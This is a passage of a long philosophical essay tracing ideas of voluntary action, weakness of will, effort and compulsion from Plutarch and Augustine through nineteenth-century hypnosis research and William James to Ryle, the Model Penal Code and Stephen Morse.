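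Plutarch's best argument concerns people who judge that they ought to love their parents rather than a mistress and find that they cannot. If emotions were judgements, their love should follow their judgement. The Stoics conceded that only judgements that set off a violent impulse are emotions, and Plutarch takes this as an admission that the thing that judges is different from the thing that is stirred. The argument does show that judging differs from feeling, but not that a struggle "splits the soul in two", as he puts it, since one undivided person can do both.

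### Augustine's chain

Augustine failed to act even though his judgement was not wavering. In 386 he was teaching rhetoric in Milan and wanted to give up his career and his sexual life to become a baptised Christian. In Book VIII of his *Confessions* (trans. Maria Boulding, 1997) he says he used to excuse his delay by claiming to be uncertain of the truth, but could no longer do so because he was now certain.

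He explains this by habit. He says he was bound by the iron of his own will, not by a chain anyone else had put on him. A perverted will produces lust, giving in to lust produces habit, and unchecked habit becomes necessity (*necessitas*, which Boulding translates as "compulsion"). He compares himself to a man who knows it is time to get up but keeps murmuring that he wants one more minute. Habit then drags the mind along against its will, but he thinks the mind deserves this because it slipped into the habit willingly.

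Some thirteen centuries later, John Locke described much the same process without claiming that it ends in necessity. In *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, he describes a drunkard who sees that he is ruining his health and his estate. Between drinking bouts the man resolves to stop, but at the usual hour his habitual thirst and the thought of missing his companions make him uneasy, and he goes back to the tavern. Each visit makes the next one harder to avoid. For Locke, the drunkard still goes because he wills to go. "Necessity" may be too strong a word even for Augustine's case, since he says that by the end only a slender bond held him, and he did break it.

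During his crisis in a garden, Augustine tore his hair, beat his forehead and clasped his knees, and noticed that his limbs did whatever he wanted. Yet he could not do the one thing that required only an act of will. He writes that the body obeys the mind at once, but the mind meets resistance when it commands itself. This puzzled him because a mind that orders itself to will something must already will it, or it would not give the order. He concluded that his mind did not will it completely, and that he had two incomplete wills, each with what the other lacked.

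Augustine insisted that both of his conflicting wills were his own. The Manichees, whose religion he had once followed, took inner conflict as evidence that each person contains two natures with two minds, one good and one evil. Augustine replied that people can be torn between options that are all evil or all good. A man may hesitate between poison and a dagger, or on the same day between the circus, the theatre, a burglary and an adultery. Another may be unable to choose between reading Saint Paul, enjoying a psalm and discussing the gospel. By the Manichees' reasoning, the first man would need several evil natures and the second several good ones. Augustine also asked them about a man who cannot decide between the theatre and Augustine's church. They would have to admit that the attraction of the church is good, which they refused to do, or find two evil natures in one person, which contradicted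 their doctrine. They could avoid both only by accepting that a single soul can have conflicting impulses.

The counting argument is an objection to anyone who infers a separate source from every conflict, including Plato. But Augustine does not keep strictly to "both are mine". He says that he was on both sides, though more on the side of the desires he approved, and that in the others he was "not really the agent", because he mostly endured them against his will. He then blames "the sin that dwelt within me", a phrase from Saint Paul. So he owns both wills when he argues with the Manichees, but sides with one will when he describes how the struggle felt. These positions are compatible if owning a desire is different from identifying with it, but Augustine does not say what the difference is.

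A chance cue from outside finally helped Augustine do what he had long wanted to do but could not. He heard a child in a nearby house singing "Pick it up and read" over and over. He could not recall any game with such words, so he took them for a divine command. He opened the letters of Paul and read the first verse he saw, which told him to give up drunkenness and debauchery. After that he was no longer in doubt.

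### Aquinas on the lion and the stag

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas returned to the question of whether attractive objects make our acts involuntary. His discussion is in the *Summa Theologiae*, available online as New Advent's *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary*. He begins with the objection that no human act seems to be voluntary, because a voluntary act must have its source within the agent, but objects outside people move their appetite.

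Aquinas answers that the inner source of a voluntary act need not be its *first* source. An act is voluntary if it comes from a principle within the agent and the agent has some knowledge of the act's end. In the physics of his time, a falling stone moves down by its own tendency, but it has no knowledge of its end. When a lion sees a stag approaching and begins to move towards it, the stag prompts the movement through the lion's senses, but the movement comes from the lion's own appetite. Violence moves a thing against its inclination, so a desirable object does the will no violence, because it moves the will in accordance with the will's inclination. This is close to Chrysippus's cylinder, except that Aquinas also requires knowledge of the end, which a cylinder cannot have.

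Animals know an end only imperfectly. They perceive what they are after but do not understand it as an end or see how an act would be a means to it, so they cannot deliberate and they move at once. Aquinas calls their acts voluntary in an imperfect sense and holds that praise and blame do not apply to them. The lion acts voluntarily in this sense. A human being can think about the end and the means and then pursue the end or not.

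A dieter deep in conversation eats much as the lion hunts, at once and without deliberating, but unlike the lion he is able to deliberate. Aquinas's account of omissions suggests that he eats voluntarily. If a ship sinks because the helmsman has stopped steering, people attribute the loss to him, provided that he could have steered and ought to have done so. Failing to consider something can be voluntary in the same way. The dieter could have thought of his diet and, having resolved to keep to it, ought to have done so. This reasoning assumes that he could have directed his attention to the diet, which is less certain when he is absorbed in conversation.

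Aquinas next distinguishes the will's own act, wanting something, from the acts it commands, such as walking. Force can hold a man's legs or drag his body, but nobody can force him to will, because a movement against his inclination would not be an act of his will. If the dieter does nothing but is happy for the neighbour to push his hand into the dish, Aquinas would not call the movement involuntary, because the dieter contributes his willingness to undergo it.

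Aquinas agrees with Aristotle that sailors who throw their cargo overboard out of fear in a storm act voluntarily. He considers the act involuntary only when it is viewed apart from the storm.

Aquinas thinks desire makes an act more voluntary, not involuntary, because it inclines the will towards the object. A man who acts from fear still finds the act repugnant in itself, whereas a man who yields to desire no longer has the will that used to reject it. This may be true of some people who give in, but it is not true of Plutarch's lover, who sees his mistake while he is making it. Like the crew in the storm, he wants to do the thing now and also finds it repugnant. Aquinas allows an exception where desire destroys knowledge altogether, as in someone it has driven mad. That person's acts are neither voluntary nor involuntary, like those of anything that lacks reason.

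### Locke's locked room and Kant's impulses

Locke holds that the opposite of "voluntary" is "involuntary", not "necessary". His example is a man who is glad to stay in a room that he could not leave. Locke speaks of compulsion when a movement begins or continues against a person's preference, and of restraint when something stops a movement that the person wills. Neither happens to the man while he wants to stay. Locke also thinks that a paralysed man sits still voluntarily if he prefers to, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* mentions Stuart's worry that someone who knows he cannot move cannot willingly refrain from moving. Liberty, for Locke, is the further power to do a thing or not as one prefers. It belongs to people and not to their wills, so he thinks that asking whether the will is free makes no more sense than asking whether virtue is square.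 In the second edition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added that people can suspend the fulfilment of their desires. Leisinger argues that Locke's liberty requires this power to suspend and examine desire, which a dieter could have even if he never paused to think before eating nuts.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant says that sensory impulses *affect* both animal and human choice but *necessitate* only the choice of animals. Human beings can determine themselves independently of such impulses. The dish attracts the dieter as prey attracts a lion, but only the lion has to follow the impulse. Kant later added, in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), that an incentive moves a free being to act only if he has adopted it into a maxim, a general rule for acting. This resembles Stoic assent and is similarly hard to apply to the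 absent-minded eater, who is not aware of having adopted any rule about nuts. Chrysippus was content for assent to follow from a character that fate had formed, but Kant denied that natural causes could determine a free choice.

### Bentham's footnote

In a footnote to his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham explains that he avoids the word "voluntary" because people use it in three ways. They may mean that an act is *intentional*: the will had something to do with it. They may mean that it is *uncoerced*, because no painful motive determined the will. Or they may mean that it is *spontaneous*, because the motive, pleasant or painful, occurred to the person without anyone else suggesting it.

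The table applies each meaning to the dish of nuts, the crew in the storm, and Elizabeth, who donates because a charity worker threatens to kill someone.

| Case | Intentional | Uncoerced | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour pushes the dieter's hand into the dish | No | No | No |
| The dieter eats while talking | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| The dieter eats because the host says "do have some" | Yes | Yes | No |
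| The dieter refuses because he enjoys being fit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The dieter refuses because he is afraid of falling ill | Yes | No | Yes |
| Elizabeth donates under threat | Yes | No | No |
| The crew decide for themselves to throw the cargo overboard | Yes | No | Yes |

Bentham's "intentional" covers nearly every act that isn't forced, so it comes close to the weak standard, which is met whenever nobody forced the movement. The doubtful case is the dieter who eats while talking. Bentham requires only that the will had "any concern at all" with the act, and perhaps it did, since the dieter's will could have stopped the hand but didn't.

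His "uncoerced" fits coerced acts well but doesn't match the divisions between the other kinds. It depends on whether the motive was painful, not on whether anyone made a threat, so the storm coerces the crew as much as the charity worker coerces Elizabeth. It also excludes many acts of resisting temptation. Someone who leaves the nuts alone for fear of a heart attack has a painful motive, so in this sense he refrains less voluntarily than the man beside him eats. Locke held that some present uneasiness lies behind every change in what a person does, and if uneasiness counts as pain, hardly any act is uncoerced.

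Bentham's term "spontaneous" excludes only acts that another person suggests. It looks like the closest match for acts that the surroundings do not prompt, but it covers some cue-triggered acts and not others. A dieter who eats nuts because they are within reach acts spontaneously, and one who eats them because the host offers them does not, although the dieter may give both acts the same amount of thought. Bentham also observes that "involuntary" has no matching use. People call an act involuntary when it was unintended or constrained, but nobody says that a guest who accepted a nut from the host took it involuntarily.

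None of the three meanings distinguishes resisting acts from other acts. An act can be intentional, uncoerced and spontaneous when the person simply did what he felt like doing and no habit or principle prevailed over anything. A resisting act also need not be spontaneous, since a dieter may refuse food only because a friend reminds him of his diet. Augustine struggled for years towards his decision in the garden, but it was not spontaneous either if the voice next door counts as somebody's suggestion.

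## Suggestion and effort in nineteenth-century psychology

In one of the senses Bentham listed, an act is voluntary only if nobody else suggested the motive for it. He did not explain how a suggestion leads anyone to act, which physicians and psychologists began to study by experiment during the nineteenth century. They used "suggestion" to mean the process in which an idea from outside produces belief or action before the person has weighed it.

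### From magnetism to ideo-motor action

The medical study of suggestion grew out of animal magnetism, a treatment with which Franz Mesmer produced violent "crises" in his patients. Jean-Martin Charcot, the leading neurologist at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, recounts this history in *Hypnotism and Crime* (1890). A royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin and Antoine Lavoisier condemned the treatment in 1784, partly because people tend to imitate the crises they see. Mesmer's disciple, the Marquis de Puységur, tried to avoid the crises and discovered artificial somnambulism, a sleep-like state in which people hear instructions and carry them out. He also noticed that his subjects resisted some instructions, and one warned that he would have a crisis if anyone compelled him to follow a suggestion he did not accept.

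The English physiologist William Carpenter brought the word "suggestion" into physiology with his 1852 lecture *On the influence of suggestion in modifying and directing muscular movement, independently of volition*. He used the term "ideo-motor action" for movement that an idea produces without a decision to move, and sometimes without the person noticing.

The principle could explain two popular puzzles. In table-turning, people rested their hands on a table and waited for it to move, and it often did, although they all sincerely denied pushing it. In the pendulum trick, someone tried to hold a weight on a thread still, and it swung in the direction the holder expected. If expecting a movement is enough to make the muscles contract slightly, neither case requires spirits or an unknown force. The sitters push the table without knowing it, so their sincere denials are not evidence against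 this explanation. Aristotle could have called their pushing involuntary through ignorance, but not through force, since the movement comes from the sitters themselves.

### Crimes with pasteboard daggers

By the 1880s two groups of French researchers disagreed about what suggestion could do. According to the encyclopedia article *Jules Liégeois*, Charcot's circle in Paris was nicknamed the "Hysteria School", and the group in Nancy, whose best-known member was the physician Hippolyte Bernheim, was nicknamed the "Suggestion School". The Paris group held that only people with a tendency to hysteria could be hypnotized. Bernheim denied this and also claimed that people had committed real murders under hypnotic suggestion.

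Charcot describes how an experimenter could stage such a murder. The experimenter hypnotises a man, tells him that a certain A is his enemy and must die, and hands him a pasteboard dagger. He orders the man to stab A the next day, or ten days later, and to forget who gave the order. A suitable subject, now awake, strikes with a steady hand at the appointed hour. If the method is poison, the experimenter gives him a harmless powder.

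Charcot called these acts "laboratory crimes" and doubted they could happen in real life. Some subjects refuse, asking why they should kill a man who has always been kind to them. Suitable subjects are rare and take time to train. If the victim fails to appear, the subject usually has a hysterical fit instead of waiting for another chance. Above all, nobody had found a real crime of this kind. When newspapers reported in 1885 that a woman had committed a series of thefts under suggestion, Charcot examined her. He found that she had stolen one coverlet to buy morphine and was not hypnotisable.

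Most of these points show that hypnosis would be an unreliable way to commit murder, not that a hypnotised person could never be made to kill. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, because a hypnotist who can order a subject to forget him may escape detection. Charcot also accepted that repeated hypnosis could break down a woman's resistance to the hypnotist's sexual demands, and he cited a jury that in 1865 treated such a case as rape. If suggestion could overcome moral resistance there, he needed to explain why it could not overcome resistance to killing.

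But the demonstrations are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who stabs with a pasteboard dagger on a doctor's orders may assume the doctor will not let anyone come to harm. An experimenter could rule this out only by risking a real killing. *The forgotten Gilles de la Tourette* reports that Georges Gilles de la Tourette, Charcot's pupil in Paris, dismissed the armed demonstrations of Jules Liégeois, a law professor at Nancy, although his own were just the same.

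In one of Gilles de la Tourette's demonstrations, a woman woke from hypnosis, took a gun and shot a junior doctor, then said she had done it because his treatment was poor. This is a problem for anyone who identifies voluntary acts by the agent's answer to the question "Why?", because the reason she gave was probably not what made her shoot.

A murder trial then brought the dispute into court. A bailiff named Gouffé was killed in Paris on 26 July 1889, and his killers took his body in a trunk to near Lyon, where it was found. According to *Murder under hypnosis*, the defence of Gabrielle Bompard, one of the two defendants, argued that she had acted unconsciously under the hypnotic influence of her older lover. After the trial, Gilles de la Tourette proclaimed in *L'Épilogue d'un procès célèbre* (1891) that his teachers' ideas had triumphed. But the court had decided only whether to punish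 the two defendants, and its verdict could not establish what hypnosis can make other people do.

### Ideas that turn into movements

In 1890 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin wrote that will seems to be entirely absent in a hypnotised patient, so that any suggestion passes at once into action. This is hard to reconcile with the subjects who refused to kill. William James's explanation was that a hypnotised man does whatever the hypnotist suggests because no other idea in his mind opposes it. If someone asks him what he is thinking about, he will probably reply "nothing". This explanation allows for refusals, since a subject who refuses presumably still has an opposing idea.

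James applied this explanation to waking life as well. He held that ideo-motor action, which he thought Carpenter had treated as a curiosity, was "simply the normal process stripped of disguise".

James's chapter "Will" begins with how a movement becomes voluntary. Nobody can will a movement for the first time, because they have no idea of it yet. It must first happen by reflex, by instinct or at random, and leave a memory of how it felt or looked. That memory later serves as the movement's "mental cue". James denied that people also feel the nervous energy going out to the muscles, as many psychologists thought. His evidence included a patient who could move his arms but had no feeling in them. With his eyes covered, the man judged two empty bottles of 250 grams and a bottle of mercury weighing 1,850 grams equally heavy. If he could feel the energy he was sending out, he should have noticed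 the difference.

James next asks whether a person needs anything besides the idea, such as an inner command or *fiat*. He answers that usually nothing more is needed. In one of his examples, he sees a pin on the floor while talking and picks it up. In another, he goes on eating nuts and raisins after dinner in the heat of conversation, and seeing the fruit, with a fleeting notion that he may eat it, is enough. The dieter at the dish of nuts is a variation on this second example. James admits that it is often hard to say whether such acts are voluntary or reflex.

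James based his theory of voluntary action on the experience of getting out of bed on a freezing morning in a room without a fire. A man may lie there for an hour telling himself he must get up, while the warmth of the bed and the thought of the cold keep the idea from taking effect. Then he drifts into thinking about the day ahead, the idea of getting up comes back, and because nothing opposes it for a moment, he finds that he has got up. James concluded that every idea of a movement produces that movement to some degree, and produces it fully unless an opposing idea is present. He thought performers who seem to read minds detect the slight muscular movements that people make even when trying not to.

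The rule is difficult to test. James asks the reader to imagine crooking a finger while keeping it straight. The finger tingles but stays still, and he explains that the reader is also thinking of its *not* moving. Whenever an idea fails to produce a movement, he can suppose that another idea blocked it. He adds in a note that the idea must also be intense enough, which gives him another way to explain away failures. The rule makes a real prediction only if psychologists can find out what else a person is thinking without inferring it from whether the person moved. Later psychologists looked for a way to do this in experiments on priming.

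### How deliberation ends

When opposing ideas block each other, a person deliberates. James describes five ways in which deliberation ends, although he introduces them as four chief types. In the "reasonable" kind of decision, the arguments settle by themselves, usually because the person sees that the case falls under a principle they already follow. Sometimes a tired person lets an outside accident decide. In other cases, a person suddenly finds themselves acting on an impulse from within, almost as a spectator. A decision can also follow a change of mood, when trivial aims lose their appeal because of grief or fear. Augustine's conversion after he read the verse from Paul may have been partly of this kind.

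In the remaining kind of decision, the person makes an effort. Both alternatives stay in view, and the person feels what they are giving up as they give it up. James thinks such decisions are rare, and that people overestimate how often they occur because they remember how hard it would have been to decide while they were still hesitating.

A person can resist without effort. A dieter who passes up the nuts because he sees them as something he doesn't eat makes a decision of the reasonable kind, and he may not feel any struggle.

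Effort matters most when the will is unhealthy. In the *explosive* will, impulses turn into acts before anything can check them, or are too strong to check. James says many drunkards do not thirst for drink and may even dislike the taste, but when they see or think of a bottle, they find themselves preparing to drink. A man named Glénadal had a persistent urge to kill his mother and later his sister-in-law. He fought it for years by staying in the army, and finally had his brother tie him up before he entered an asylum. The drunkards lack restraint, while Glénadal had strong restraint but an even stronger impulse. James warns that behaviour alone often cannot show whether weak restraint or a strong impulse is the cause.

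The will is *obstructed* when a person fails to act at all, or fails to act on what they think best. Some patients reason well and want to act but spend whole days in bed. James also includes people who constantly see the better course and take the worse. He compares their higher motives to a wayfarer who calls out to an express train that never stops for him. This is akrasia, but Aristotle's comparison with a sleeper does not fit it, because these people know perfectly well what they are doing, though the knowledge no longer moves them to act.

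### The ideal motive and the propensity

James thinks effort keeps an unwelcome idea in mind. A drunkard has no physical difficulty leaving a glass of brandy alone, but he always finds some other way to describe drinking it. The brand is new to him, or it is Christmas, or a drink will help him sleep. If he can hold on to the thought that this is being a drunkard and nothing else, he probably won't remain one for long. Similarly, an exhausted sailor on a wreck keeps pumping by thinking of the sea that will drown him rather than of his sore hands. James later adds that attention is not always enough. The person may also have to consent to the act while opposing thoughts are still present, and James says he cannot analyse this consent further.

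He summarises the struggle in two inequalities, where *I* is the ideal motive, *P* the propensity that opposes it, and *E* the effort:

*I* < *P*, but *I* + *E* > *P*.

In James's account, the ideal motive is too weak to prevail by itself, but it prevails when effort is added. He calls moral action "action in the line of the greatest resistance". He bases this partly on how people talk. A moral person speaks of conquering his temptations, but a drunkard never says he has conquered his sobriety.

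Whenever someone resists a propensity, the effort *E* must by definition have been greater than *P* − *I*, the strength of the propensity minus that of the ideal motive. If the only evidence of effort is that the ideal motive won, then *E* just names that outcome without explaining it. James says both that the strength of the resistance to be overcome determines the amount of effort and that people can seemingly make as much effort as they please. Both can be true only if the resistance determines how much effort a person *needs*, which the person may or may not make.

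The German psychologist Theodor Lipps, whose view James reports, thought that effort adds no force. In his account, two sets of ideas each use up force in cancelling the other, and the feeling of effort is a sign of that loss. People call the larger set "myself" and the smaller one "the resistance", although both belong to them. James admired this account's simplicity and thought that science could accept it. He believed in free will, but for ethical reasons. He thought psychology could never settle the question, because nobody can measure whether a person could have made more effort than they did.

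Effort can be a real cause without being free in this sense. If holding the word "drunkard" in mind for ten seconds keeps a man from drinking, his attention has made a difference, and *E* is more than a name for the result. But something must also explain why he attended to that word. If a motive explains it, effort is one of the ways motives work rather than a separate force. Philosophers who explain self-control by attention still face this problem.

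James describes deliberation as one complex thought that includes both alternatives and the fact that they conflict. Deciding changes that thought into another. He places the opposition in the brain, where some nervous currents block or assist others. He calls it a fable that separate agents called "ideas" fight within the mind.

### Dewey on the feeling of effort

James considered the idea that the feeling of moral effort is only tension in the brow, throat and breathing, but thought it too extreme. John Dewey accepted something close to it in *The Psychology of Effort* (1897). One person whose report he collected had five minutes to decide whether to go to the city, and ended up on the edge of the chair with their jaw clenched and a fist so tight that the nails left marks in the palm. Dewey admitted that such reports do not prove that effort consists of these sensations, which might only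 accompany it. But many people told him that they could not keep up an effort with their muscles relaxed.

He then asks what distinguishes effort from other bodily sensations, and rejects the answer that it is the feeling of exerting energy. Someone absorbed in a symphony may be intensely active and feel no effort, while someone trying to fix a tiny moving speck on a wall does little and feels great strain. A person who repeats a monotonous movement feels most effort when their strength gives out and the movement almost stops, although on James's picture *E* should be low at that point.

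Dewey argues that people feel effort when two activities that should combine interfere with each other. A person peering at a faint mark pictures what it might be, but the strain in the eyes and forehead keeps interrupting the picture. A learner on a bicycle imagines riding in balance while the familiar movements of walking keep intruding. In both cases the means conflict with the end. If the person gives up the end, or attends only to the strain, the sense of effort disappears.

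Dewey also criticised Baldwin, who had described effort as opposition between the self and the muscles. Dewey argued that muscles cannot oppose a self that has not begun to do anything. The two opposed activities both belong to the person, and which one seems to be "me" changes as the action develops. He said that people can think about an unpleasant duty for a long time without effort, until they start to act on it and it interferes with what they are already doing. He also denied that attention explains effort, because people notice that they are attending only when their attention is divided.

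If Dewey is right, the feeling of effort is poor evidence for an extra force, because it accompanies blocked action rather than power. But his account leaves open which of the two activities will win. A dieter may feel the same tension whether he refuses the nuts or gives in.

### Acting against one's express will

In *Attention and Will* (1895), Alexander Shand studied cases in which the will fails and people do things while expressly willing not to. He argued that an addict's craving may move his body against his will, so the power to produce movement cannot be what makes something an act of will. Attention, desire and effort cannot be what makes it one either, because all three can be on the side of the craving. Shand also rejected the idea that willing consists in identifying with one motive, since he thought that identifying with a motive only means willing it. He concluded that willing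 is a unique state that nobody can analyse. G. F. Stout summarised and answered this argument in *Voluntary Action* (1896), which the blog page *H. P. Grice and G. F. Stout* (2025) reprints.

Shand's argument is a serious objection to James's claim that volition involves only attention with effort. An addict can give his craving his full attention and still will against it. James's addition of consent might meet the objection, but he also said that consent cannot be analysed, which is close to Shand's conclusion.

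Stout thought volition could be analysed as a desire together with the judgement that, so far as it depends on us, we will bring about what we desire. On his view, someone who is undecided does not yet know what they will do. Once they judge that they will take one course, they must also judge that they will not take an incompatible one, so the opposing desires cease to be motives. Any that persist are only obstacles, like bad weather.

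Stout tests the definition on a soldier who is climbing a crag at night with his company to surprise a castle. A sneeze could get them killed. He struggles not to sneeze but feels that he is going to, and he does. He judged that he would sneeze, and he wanted the relief, so the sneeze seems to be voluntary under the definition. Stout replies that a voluntary act happens *because* of the judgement, whereas the soldier judges that he will sneeze because the sneeze is already coming.

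This works for the sneeze but is harder to apply to a craving. A dieter might think "I am going to eat those nuts" because he notices how badly he wants them. He may be deciding to eat them, or he may be predicting that his resolution will fail. Stout would say that the desire is a motive for the judgement in the first case and only evidence for it in the second. But he may not be able to explain this difference without presupposing the idea of a decision.

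He distinguishes three possibilities when a man yields to a craving for drink or opium. The man may decide to take it, which makes the act voluntary at the time but contrary to what he wills over his life as a whole. He may still be hesitating when he finds that he is already swallowing the drink. Or he may have resolved not to drink and drink anyway, as the soldier sneezes. In ordinary speech, all three may count as giving in.

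Stout explains how a voluntary act can still be contrary to a man's will over a lifetime. The man would be much the same person without his craving, but if he lost all the interests that oppose it, little except the craving would remain. This works for a poet who takes opium, such as Coleridge, whom Stout mentions. It works less well for a gambler whose friendships, plans and daily routine all depend on gambling. By this test, gambling would express his will, and one evening's attempt to stop would be the isolated impulse.

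Stout also explains action in the line of greatest resistance without an extra force. A resolution can outlast the desire that produced it because people arrange other plans around it, treat failure as their own defeat, and dislike returning to indecision. Someone can also deliberately strengthen a weak motive, for example by recalling pleasant walks when he would rather sit and read, but some stronger motive must lead him to do so. The aim need not be good for a resolution to gain strength in these ways. Stout's example is a man who resolves to commit a murder and carries it out when he faces his innocent victim, although he could never have formed the resolution in the victim's presence. Such a man might well say that he had overcome his pity, although James thought that only moral people spoke this way, about their temptations.

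## Law and philosophy since 1949: can a desire compel?

Shand and Stout disagreed about how to define an act of will, but neither doubted that people perform such acts. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that there are none. If he was right, a craving cannot compel people by overpowering their acts of will, and lawyers and philosophers need another way to explain what happens when people do things they are desperate not to do.

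### Ryle's case against volitions

Ryle attacked a doctrine he traced mainly to Descartes. It holds that each person has a body, which anyone can observe, and a mind outside space, which only its owner can observe. Ryle called this "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". He compared it to the mistake of a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. According to this doctrine, a person who wants something to happen must perform a further mental act, a volition, to move their muscles. A movement is voluntary if a volition caused it.

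In his chapter on the will in *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle objects that nobody ever reports volitions, or acts of will. People do not say that they performed five quick and easy volitions before lunch, and they would not know how to answer if someone asked whether volitions are tiring or can become habitual. Nobody can observe another person's volitions either, so if voluntariness depended on them, judges and parents could only guess whether an act was voluntary, although they settle such questions every day.

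Ryle's best-known objection is a regress. People do mental things voluntarily too, such as concentrating on algebra, so we can ask whether a volition is itself voluntary. If a man cannot help willing to pull a trigger, it would be absurd to call his pulling it voluntary. But if his volition is voluntary, then under the theory it must come from an earlier volition, and that one from another, without end. A defender might say that the word "voluntary" does not apply to volitions. Ryle answers that "virtuous" and "wicked" would then not apply to them either, which would embarrass moralists who rely on volitions.

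Ryle's regress argument works only if volitions are actions, which a defender can deny. In *Act and Crime* (1993), the legal philosopher Michael Moore takes volitions to be simple intentions to move the body, which carry out a person's wider intentions, beliefs and desires. Audi, in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility* (1994), replies that an intention is a state, whereas whatever triggers a movement has to be an event, and suggests that volitions are a kind of trying. Moore also suggests that people do not notice their volitions because the awareness they had while learning a skill faded with practice. So Ryle refuted one theory of volitions, but not every theory in which something in the mind triggers a voluntary movement.

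Ryle's own account doesn't need a hidden event. Suppose a boy ties a granny knot when he should have tied a reef knot. His teacher finds out whether he had learned to tie reef knots and usually got them right, and whether he was forced to tie the wrong knot, had a fever or had numb fingers. If he knew how and nothing prevented him, the bad knot was his fault.

Ryle concludes that people ordinarily use "voluntary" and "involuntary" only of acts that ought not to be done. If someone is blamed for making a noise, it matters whether it was a laugh, which they could have helped, or a sneeze. Nobody asks whether a boy could have helped getting his sum right. Philosophers stretched the word to cover good acts too, and Ryle thinks this is partly why they have a problem of free will.

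On this view, the dieter who eats from the dish of nuts while talking eats voluntarily, since he knew how to leave them alone and paid no attention. The dieter who refuses the nuts has done nothing wrong, so the question of whether he refused voluntarily does not arise. This is an odd result, because by the strong standard his refusal is the clearest example of a voluntary act.

But Ryle admits that "voluntary" has another use, which need not involve blame. It distinguishes soldiers who volunteer from conscripts, and yachtsmen who sail out to sea from those carried out by the wind. To tell whether a yachtsman went out voluntarily, one can ask whether bad news from home or a warning from the coastguard would have stopped him. By this test, the dieter refuses the nuts voluntarily if he would have eaten them on, say, his doctor's orders.

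Ryle also disagrees with James about effort. He describes strength of will as a tendency to stick to tasks, and an effort of will as sticking to one when the obstacles or temptations are unusually great. Nothing in this account corresponds to James's *E*, the extra quantity that tips the balance. A man who clenches his fists before going to the dentist shows that he is afraid of backing out, and he may still back out.

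John Hyman agrees with Ryle that voluntariness is not a psychological property that a volition gives to a movement. But Hyman doesn't restrict the word "voluntary" to bad acts. He defines a voluntary act as one not done out of compulsion or ignorance, and a good deed can fit that definition. The definition also separates two questions that the theory of volitions had combined: whether someone meant to do something and whether they have an excuse for it. It doesn't say what counts as compulsion, so it cannot settle whether a craving ever does.

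### What the criminal law counts as an act

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Under Section 2.01, nobody is guilty of an offence unless their conduct includes a voluntary act, or a failure to do something they were physically able to do. The section lists what is not voluntary: a reflex or convulsion, movement during unconsciousness or sleep, conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion, and any other movement that is not a product of the person's conscious or habitual "effort or determination".

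The conduct only has to *include* a voluntary act. A driver who has a convulsion at the wheel does not crash voluntarily, but he may have chosen to drive knowing that he was prone to convulsions. *Consciousness and the Criminal Law's Voluntary Act Requirement* (2002) points out that the section never defines "voluntary" and only gives examples. Australia's federal code defines conduct as voluntary only if it is a product of the person's will, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *4.2 Voluntariness*, but Ryle would have said that this definition explains nothing.

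Under the American wording, a habitual movement can be a product of someone's determination. The section doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the person could have stopped. vLex's *Voluntary Act*, a legal reference entry, applies this test to impulsive acts. It says that a hiker who slips and grabs a bystander's arm acts voluntarily if he is physically and mentally capable of restraint. A driver who changes gear without thinking can likewise stop if something goes wrong. If the law excluded habitual movement, it would also have to acquit a practised driver who went through a red light while thinking about something else.

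Under section 2.01, refusing the nuts is clearly a voluntary act and the movement of the pushed hand is not. The section counts a dieter's eating from habit as voluntary, but not eating because a hypnotist said to, although in both cases something outside the person triggers a movement he did not decide on. This distinction apparently rests on the assumption that the dieter could have stopped himself and the hypnotised man could not. That is doubtful, since Charcot reported that some hypnotised subjects refused to commit crimes.

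*Culpability and Control* lists nine ways in which a person's leg might rise. A tap on the knee may produce a reflex, or a much stronger person may pull the leg up. Neither is a voluntary act. A person may also raise his leg because someone threatens to kill him, or kick at a rabid dog he is hallucinating because of a drug. These people move their own legs, so the law can excuse them only on other grounds, such as duress or mistake. Aristotle likewise counted most acts under threat as voluntary but sometimes pardonable.

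In *A Mind to Blame*, Denno argues that the law's division of acts into voluntary and involuntary has no valid scientific foundation, and proposes a third category, "semi-voluntary" acts. This would suit the many cases in which control is a matter of degree, but courts would have to draw two boundaries instead of one.

### Morse on irresistible impulses

Section 2.01 does not mention people who act under an overwhelming desire. An addict is awake when he reaches for a drug, his movements are his own, and he knows what he is doing. If the law is to excuse him, it must be because the desire compelled him.

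Stephen Morse, in *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness* (1994), thinks that much testimony to this effect rests on a confusion between causing and compelling. When a writer turns on her lamp because the room is getting dark, the darkness causes her to do it, but nobody would say that it compels her or that she needs an excuse. If every act has a cause, the presence of a cause cannot distinguish people who are responsible from people who are not. Morse would not excuse even a man whose brain tumour caused his act, if he behaved rationally and with the intent the crime requires.

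Morse recognises two kinds of compulsion, which correspond to forced and coerced acts. He excuses a coerced act on three conditions: someone or something unjustifiably threatens to make the person worse off, the wrongful act is excusable in the circumstances, and the person is not to blame for being in them. These conditions do not depend on how much pressure the person feels. A man who kills because a gunman will otherwise kill him may have an excuse even if he chooses calmly, but a man who kills to avoid a broken arm has none, however frightened he is.

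Morse applies the same test to inner pressure, where the threat is misery if the desire goes unsatisfied. A compulsive hand-washer deserves forgiveness if he walks out to wash while his wife is telling him something important, but not if he does so while she is choking. An addict may not commit armed robbery to avoid withdrawal. Someone who acts purely for pleasure faces no threat and so is not compelled, however strong the desire. A dieter who eats nuts just because they are delicious could not plead compulsion under this test.

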